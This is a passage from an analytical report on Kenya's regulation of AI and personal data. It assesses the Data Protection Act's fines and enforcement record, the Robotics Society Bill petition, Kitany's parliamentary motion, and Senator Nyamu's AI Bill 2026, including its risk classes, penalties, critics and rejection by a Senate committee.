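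Civil society groups raised the broader problem before the ministry published its AI Strategy. Matimbe, Wanjiru and Ndlovu (2024), in *Digital Policy Digest*, describe a meeting in Nairobi in January 2024 where participants agreed that the Act did not deal adequately with AI. The participants called for a policy specific to AI and an independent office, separate from the ODPC, to regulate it. Their complaint that the Act contains too little about bias and explanations is fair of the Act alone, but regulation 22 already covers much of both. Their argument that AI raises issues beyond privacy is stronger. Ogada reports that the draft AI policy would require developers and deployers to comply with the Act. The commissioner proposed in the AI Bill 2026 could overlap with the ODPC.

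### Do privacy rules help innovation?

The best recent support for Tanui's claim is a data adequacy arrangement that would let personal data move freely and securely between Kenya and the European Union. Talks on it concluded in November 2026, according to Capital FM's *Kenya, EU conclude talks on landmark data adequacy deal* (2026). Msafiri, in *Kassait wins global privacy award*, reports that Kenya is close to becoming the first African country with a mutual arrangement of this kind. It would help Kenyan companies that handle European customers' records win business, and the EU would be very unlikely to agree to it if Kenya had no privacy law. The arrangement is still only proposed, though, and it is weak evidence on whether Kenyans use a service more when they trust it. Tanui's reported remarks contain no figures on that.

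Small firms have a reasonable objection about cost. A two-person lending startup with no compliance department needs an impact assessment, a 60-day wait, bias tests and a way to provide human review. ACT notes that the ministry concedes in its own draft data policy that uniform requirements fall hardest on smaller enterprises. It asks for free templates and model contracts, and for the smallest firms to be exempt from the most demanding requirements. The templates look like an easy improvement, since they would cut costs without taking anything away from loan applicants. Exemptions are harder to justify for credit scoring, because a small lender's model can be just as wrong as a large one's.

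Fines are a smaller worry for these firms. Section 63 caps an administrative fine on a business at five million shillings or 1% of its annual turnover, whichever is *lower*. A lender with a turnover of 20 million shillings therefore faces at most 200,000. For turnovers above 500 million, the cap stays at five million, which is only 0.01% of a turnover of 50 billion, so the fine is unlikely to worry a large technology company. However, ignoring an enforcement notice is a separate offence that can bring up to two years in prison, and compensation claims have no such cap.

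The record of enforcement is mixed. Atieno (2026) reports more than 9,000 complaints since 2019, leading to 357 determinations, 134 enforcement notices, 184 compensation orders and 20 penalty notices. Determinations come to about 4% of complaints, but the rest did not necessarily go unresolved, because the ODPC can also settle disputes through mediation. The compensation orders show that ordinary people sometimes win. Still, 20 penalty notices is not many, given that more than 15,000 controllers and processors have registered and Atieno says compliance remains uneven.

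Immaculate Kassait, the outgoing Data Commissioner, recalled that some institutions answered the regulator's early letters with "Who are you?" (allAfrica, *Kassait*, 2026). She said the office had since made data protection a national conversation. But she warned that dependence on foreign platforms and limited local technical capacity weaken Kenya's position with global technology firms (allAfrica, *Kassait Warns Kenya Is Playing Catch-Up As Foreign Firms Control Digital Infrastructure*, 2026). Auditing a credit model takes much more technical skill than ordering a school to take down a child's photo.

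Weak enforcement is the more serious problem for Tanui's argument, which depends on people trusting that companies follow the rules. If lenders can ignore the Act at little risk, those that comply pay for assessments and reviews that their competitors skip, and borrowers can't easily tell which lenders comply.

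## AI laws proposed in Parliament and where Tanui stands

Parliament has considered three proposals on AI regulation since 2023: a petition for a body to license the industry, a motion for Tanui's ministry to write rules, and Senator Nyamu's Artificial Intelligence Bill, 2026 (the AI Bill). None has led to a law. Tanui does not appear to have taken a public position on any of them.

### The Robotics Society Bill

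In November 2023 Fred Ondieki Sagwe, chief executive of the Robotics Society of Kenya, petitioned the National Assembly to enact the Robotics Society Bill. The draft would have created a separate statutory body, the Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society, to regulate the industry. According to Mwanaspoti's *Why IT experts want State to reject the new robotics bill* (2024), anyone in the business of robotics or AI would have had to pay a fee, register with the new society and get a licence from it. Those who failed to register could have faced a fine of up to one million shillings, up to two years in prison, or both.

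This is close to the opposite of risk-based regulation. Someone making a chess program would need a licence, just like someone making software to diagnose cancer, and could go to prison for working without one even if the program harmed nobody. Established practitioners might also get to decide who could compete with them.

Experts criticised the draft at a committee hearing on 6 February 2024. Alex Gakuru, a law lecturer who led a delegation from the American Chamber of Commerce, called it a "national disaster". He said it dealt mostly with robotics, had no policy behind it and "simply creates offices and taxes". The experts also complained that nobody had consulted the industry. Elizabeth Mutua, a computing lecturer, said Kenya had no public datasets for building AI and no university offering a degree in it.

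Gakuru's specific complaints were mostly reasonable, though "national disaster" was an exaggeration. Mutua's complaints were less relevant, since a shortage of data and courses would be a problem under any AI law. The committee's chair, John Kiarie, replied that Kenya needed an "overarching law that does not stifle innovation" and promised to consult.

The petitioners later revised the draft heavily. The online text of *The Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023*, from the Robotics Society of Kenya, is still dated 4 September 2023 but refers to a 2025 cybercrime amendment bill. This version has no licensing requirement and offers Kenyans free membership. It would ban social scoring and facial recognition in public spaces, and set lighter rules for less risky systems. It would also promote a universal basic income and state-funded chess clubs in schools. Gakuru's complaint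 about fees applies less to this version, but Parliament may have considered a different one.

The petitions committee was slow. The National Assembly of Kenya's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) lists its response as due on 29 February 2024, but the petition was still pending on 6 March 2026. The committee had reported in September 2025 on a petition for a bankers' professional bill that reached the House on the same day as this one.

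Mzalendo's *Enactment of the Kenya Robotics and Artificial Intelligence Society Bill, 2023* (2023), a page on a website that follows Parliament, now lists the petition as concluded but gives no outcome. "Concluded" doesn't mean the committee supported the petition, since the National Assembly's tracker also uses the word for a petition that its sponsor withdrew.

Tanui is not known to have commented on the draft. The newspaper Nation reported that the draft never got support from government, regulators, civil society or the private sector. This is poor evidence of Tanui's view, because Nation didn't say which officials it meant, and an official who didn't support the draft may have ignored it rather than opposed it.

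### Kitany's motion

On 10 April 2025, two weeks after the launch of the AI Strategy, Aldai MP Marianne Kitany moved a motion urging the ministry to create a regulatory framework and ethical guidelines to control AI misuse, and a public awareness programme (Mzalendo, 2025). The motion listed harms that Tanui does not mention in his reported remarks, including algorithmic discrimination, autonomous weapons and the manipulation of financial markets.

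The National Assembly passed the motion. But it only "urges" the government to act and sets no deadline, so the ministry could ignore it without breaking any law.

Kitany was also drafting her own bill. She told Nation that it borrowed from the EU's AI Act, India's AI rules and laws in American states. These laws and rules differ so much that it's hard to guess what her bill would have contained.

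In that report, Aurelia Rono, the Principal Secretary responsible for parliamentary affairs, said the government was committed to coordinating a legislative agenda that would anchor the AI Strategy in law. Readers could easily mistake her position for Tanui's, because she had also spoken at the strategy's launch. Tanui does not appear to have responded to the motion.

The ministry started work on its AI policy seven months later. A finished policy would partly meet Kitany's request, but the AI Strategy had already recommended one, so the motion may have made no difference.

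### The regulator in the AI Bill

Press accounts of the AI Bill disagree about which bodies it would create. Parliament's digest describes two, an Office of the Artificial Intelligence Commissioner and an Advisory Committee. The law firm Oraro, whose commentary quotes many clauses, describes the same two.

HapaKenya's *A summary of the Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026) also describes an "AI Authority" that would supervise regulatory sandboxes, where firms test products under official oversight. Ngugi mentions the same authority, but in the digest the Commissioner runs the sandboxes, so both references to an authority are probably mistaken.

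The Public Service Commission would recruit candidates for Commissioner and send three names to the President, who would nominate one for Parliament's approval. The Commissioner would serve a five-year term, renewable once. The office could inspect premises and systems, demand information, summon witnesses, issue enforcement notices and impose fines. It would also keep a public register of high-risk systems.

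The bill describes the office as independent, but the President could remove the Commissioner on the Cabinet Secretary's recommendation, on grounds that include incompetence. The Commissioner could answer the allegations first, but might still worry about losing the job when investigating an AI system run by the ministry.

The Cabinet Secretary would also write the regulations, in consultation with the Commissioner, covering the criteria for each risk class, the form of assessments and how appeals work. Tanui's department would probably do much of the drafting, so it would keep considerable influence over AI rules under a law it had not proposed.

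### Risk classes and duties

The Commissioner would classify AI systems as unacceptable, high, limited or minimal risk. Unacceptable-risk systems pose severe threats, and using one would be an offence unless regulations allowed it. EY (2026) also describes the bill as risk-based.

The high-risk class looks very wide. According to the digest, it covers systems used in critical sectors, including healthcare, education, agriculture, finance, security, employment and public administration. Much of what Kenyan startups build is for these sectors. The definition Oraro quotes is narrower because it requires "significant risks". It leaves the details to regulations, which would determine how many firms faced the heaviest duties.

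Providers and deployers of high-risk systems would have to:

- assess risks and effects on human rights before deployment, and reduce the risks they find
- make the system's decisions traceable and explainable
- keep datasets and documentation
- protect the system against cyberattacks and comply with the Data Protection Act
- get consent before using a person's likeness or voice.

Other duties apply more widely. Providers and deployers must disclose what a system is for and how much of it is automated. Where AI affects jobs, providers must assess how many people might lose work and help retrain them.

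Suppose two developers adapt an open-source model to recognise maize diseases from phone photographs. If the regulations followed the digest's list of sectors, their app would be high-risk because farmers use it. They would need both assessments before launch, and would have to keep datasets and explain the app's diagnoses. They probably wouldn't have the original model's training data, so they might be unable to comply fully.

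Some testing would be reasonable, since a farmer could lose a season's crop to a wrong diagnosis. A human rights assessment is harder to justify for this app. A sandbox might let the developers test it more cheaply, but only if the Commissioner had the staff to run one.

### Penalties

The bill divides its offences into two groups. The higher maximum is a fine of five million shillings, two years in prison, or both. It applies to:

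- using a system in the unacceptable class
- deploying a high-risk system without the required assessment or safeguards
- breaking the conditions of a sandbox
- failing to carry out a workforce assessment
- using AI in the public sector contrary to the act, in a way that harms people's rights or public benefits
- making or spreading harmful AI content that uses someone's likeness without consent.

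The lower maximum penalty is a fine of one million shillings, six months in prison, or both. It covers failing to disclose, obstructing the Commissioner, and breaching ethical guidelines in a way that leads to bias, discrimination or harm. Directors and officers would also be guilty of their company's offence if they knew about it and did not exercise due diligence.

The ranking is odd because a company that gave the Commissioner false information would face a lower maximum penalty than one that failed to assess the effect on jobs. Breaching the guidelines by discriminating against people would also count as less serious than breaking a sandbox condition.

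Ngugi reports that fines could also be a percentage of annual turnover. The digest contains no such penalty, but the Commissioner could impose administrative fines set by regulations, and the Cabinet Secretary might base those fines on turnover.

### Nyamu's case

Nyamu defended the bill on the radio station Spice FM on 25 March 2026. The Standard's *Kenya's AI Bill explained* reports that she said the bill wasn't political and would not limit the use of AI. She argued that the people who wrote Kenya's data protection and technology laws could not have foreseen AI's effects. She also warned that Kenyans were taking fake information "as gospel truth" and that unregulated AI could replace their jobs.

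Her strongest point is that existing laws leave gaps. The Data Protection Act does not cover AI such as a system that monitors a factory boiler, but her bill could require a safety test for it if the regulator classed it as high-risk. *Karen Nyamu sponsors bill to regulate use of AI* (Nyarangi, 2026) also describes filling gaps in existing laws as a main aim of the bill.

The bill would do less about her other worries. Its specific offence for AI-generated content applies only to material that uses a real person's image, voice or likeness, so it would not cover a false article about vaccines that imitated no one. Workforce assessments might lead companies to retrain people, but would not stop them from cutting jobs.

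In February 2026, the month the bill came out, the High Court made an order on an urgent petition that raised similar concerns about high-risk AI. The petition argued that the lack of safeguards threatened rights including privacy and equality, iAfrica reported. Judges often make orders in urgent cases before deciding who is right, so the order doesn't establish that Kenya needs a new law.

### Objections to the AI Bill

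Many critics thought the bill was too harsh for a young industry. HapaKenya's *Kenya's proposed AI bill is a threat to innovation and freedom* (2026) reports complaints that the bill's provisions were too vague, punitive or bureaucratic. Mwanaspoti's *Why proposed law on AI is counterproductive* objects to adding another layer to an "already overburdened digital regulatory system".

The criticism of vagueness is fair for the offence of breaching ethical guidelines. The Commissioner would write the guidelines after the act passed, so people could go to prison for breaking rules that Parliament never voted on. By contrast, it is not an offence for a firm to ignore the ODPC's guidance on AI.

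Risper Onyango, a data protection expert, told The Standard that sectors should work out their own rules because one document could not cover everything. The bill leaves some room for this by letting the Commissioner delegate powers to another statutory regulator. The Commissioner could, for example, let the Central Bank oversee lending models, but would not have to.

Onyango also said the bill "does nothing to help us innovate". That overstates the case, given the sandboxes and promised training programmes, although neither would give a startup any money.

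Oraro liked much of the bill, including the demanding qualifications for the Commissioner. Its main concern was that the Commissioner's role could overlap with those of the ODPC and the agencies that enforce cybercrime law, so it asked for a clear division of roles. Otherwise, someone denied a loan by an algorithm could complain to both the ODPC and the Commissioner and get conflicting answers. Oraro also worried that inspections of training data might conflict with data protection law. This seems easier to fix, since Parliament could limit what inspectors may see and keep.

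### The Senate committee's rejection

The Senate sent the bill to its ICT committee after the first reading. The digest gives 2 May 2026 as the deadline for the committee's report, but *AI Bill Moves to Senate Committee as Public Input Window Opens* (Ngugi, 2026) gives 5 May as the deadline for public comments. The committee therefore could not have both met its deadline and considered every comment. At the end of August, Mzalendo's *The Artificial Intelligence Bill* (2026) still listed the bill as awaiting its second reading.

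On 16 October Ngugi reported that the committee had rejected it. The committee thought heavy fines, criminal liability and strict compliance duties together would drive local developers out of the market. Ngugi found this concern reasonable, because Kenyan AI startups have thin margins and little access to capital.

The committee's argument supports amending the bill more than dropping it. Senators could remove prison terms for missed assessments while keeping them for harmful deepfakes. They could also take low-stakes farming and education software out of the high-risk class, or give small firms more time.

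In December Whitehead reported a different reason, that AI legislation should wait for a national policy. Gakuru had made much the same point about the Robotics Society Bill nearly three years earlier. The argument is stronger now because the ministry has a draft policy and plans its own AI act. If the Senate passed Nyamu's bill first, Parliament might soon have to abolish the Commissioner's office or merge it with the ministry's proposed council. But the policy is already months late, and people harmed by AI in the meantime would have only existing laws to rely on.

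The outcome suits the ministry, which can now finish its policy without a rival law in place. It is unclear whether Tanui or his colleagues lobbied for it. No submission from the ministry on the bill appears to be public, and the committee received many objections from others that could explain the outcome. Tanui does not appear to have said whether he supports the bill, opposes it or wants it amended.

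### The bill and the ministry's plan

Nyamu's bill and the ministry's draft policy have a lot in common. Both would put the strictest duties on high-risk systems, register some of these publicly and rely on a standalone AI law. They differ more on the details of enforcement:

| | AI Bill 2026 | Ministry's draft policy |
|---|---|---|
| Regulator | A Commissioner, with an advisory committee | A council, with a separate AI Safety Institute to assess systems |
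| Timing | No general grace period in the digest, though many details depend on regulations | Legislation after the policy, then two or three years for systems already in use |
| Penalties | Up to five million shillings, two years in prison, or both | None until Parliament passes a law that sets them |

The Commissioner's powers are much clearer than the council's and include the audit and enforcement powers that CIPESA wanted for the council. But the Commissioner would send the annual report to the Cabinet Secretary, who would have 14 days to table it, rather than straight to Parliament as CIPESA asked.

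The difference in timing may be smaller than it looks. Even if Nyamu's act were in force, companies could not be sure which systems were high-risk until the Cabinet Secretary issued regulations, so a slow ministry could delay much of her law as well as its own.

The ministry had planned to move faster. In March 2025, Kabogo promised an AI bill within four months and said it would provide a framework for funding and regulation, according to Citizen Digital's *Senate Bill seeks establishment of AI Commissioner office with Ksh.5M fine*. That set a deadline of late July 2025, but no government bill appears to have reached Parliament. Nyamu's bill, published almost seven months after that deadline, was her own proposal rather than the one Kabogo had promised.

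The delay at least fits the AI Strategy's plan to legislate later. Tanui spoke at the same launch as Kabogo, but his reported remarks included neither the promise nor a date for legislation.
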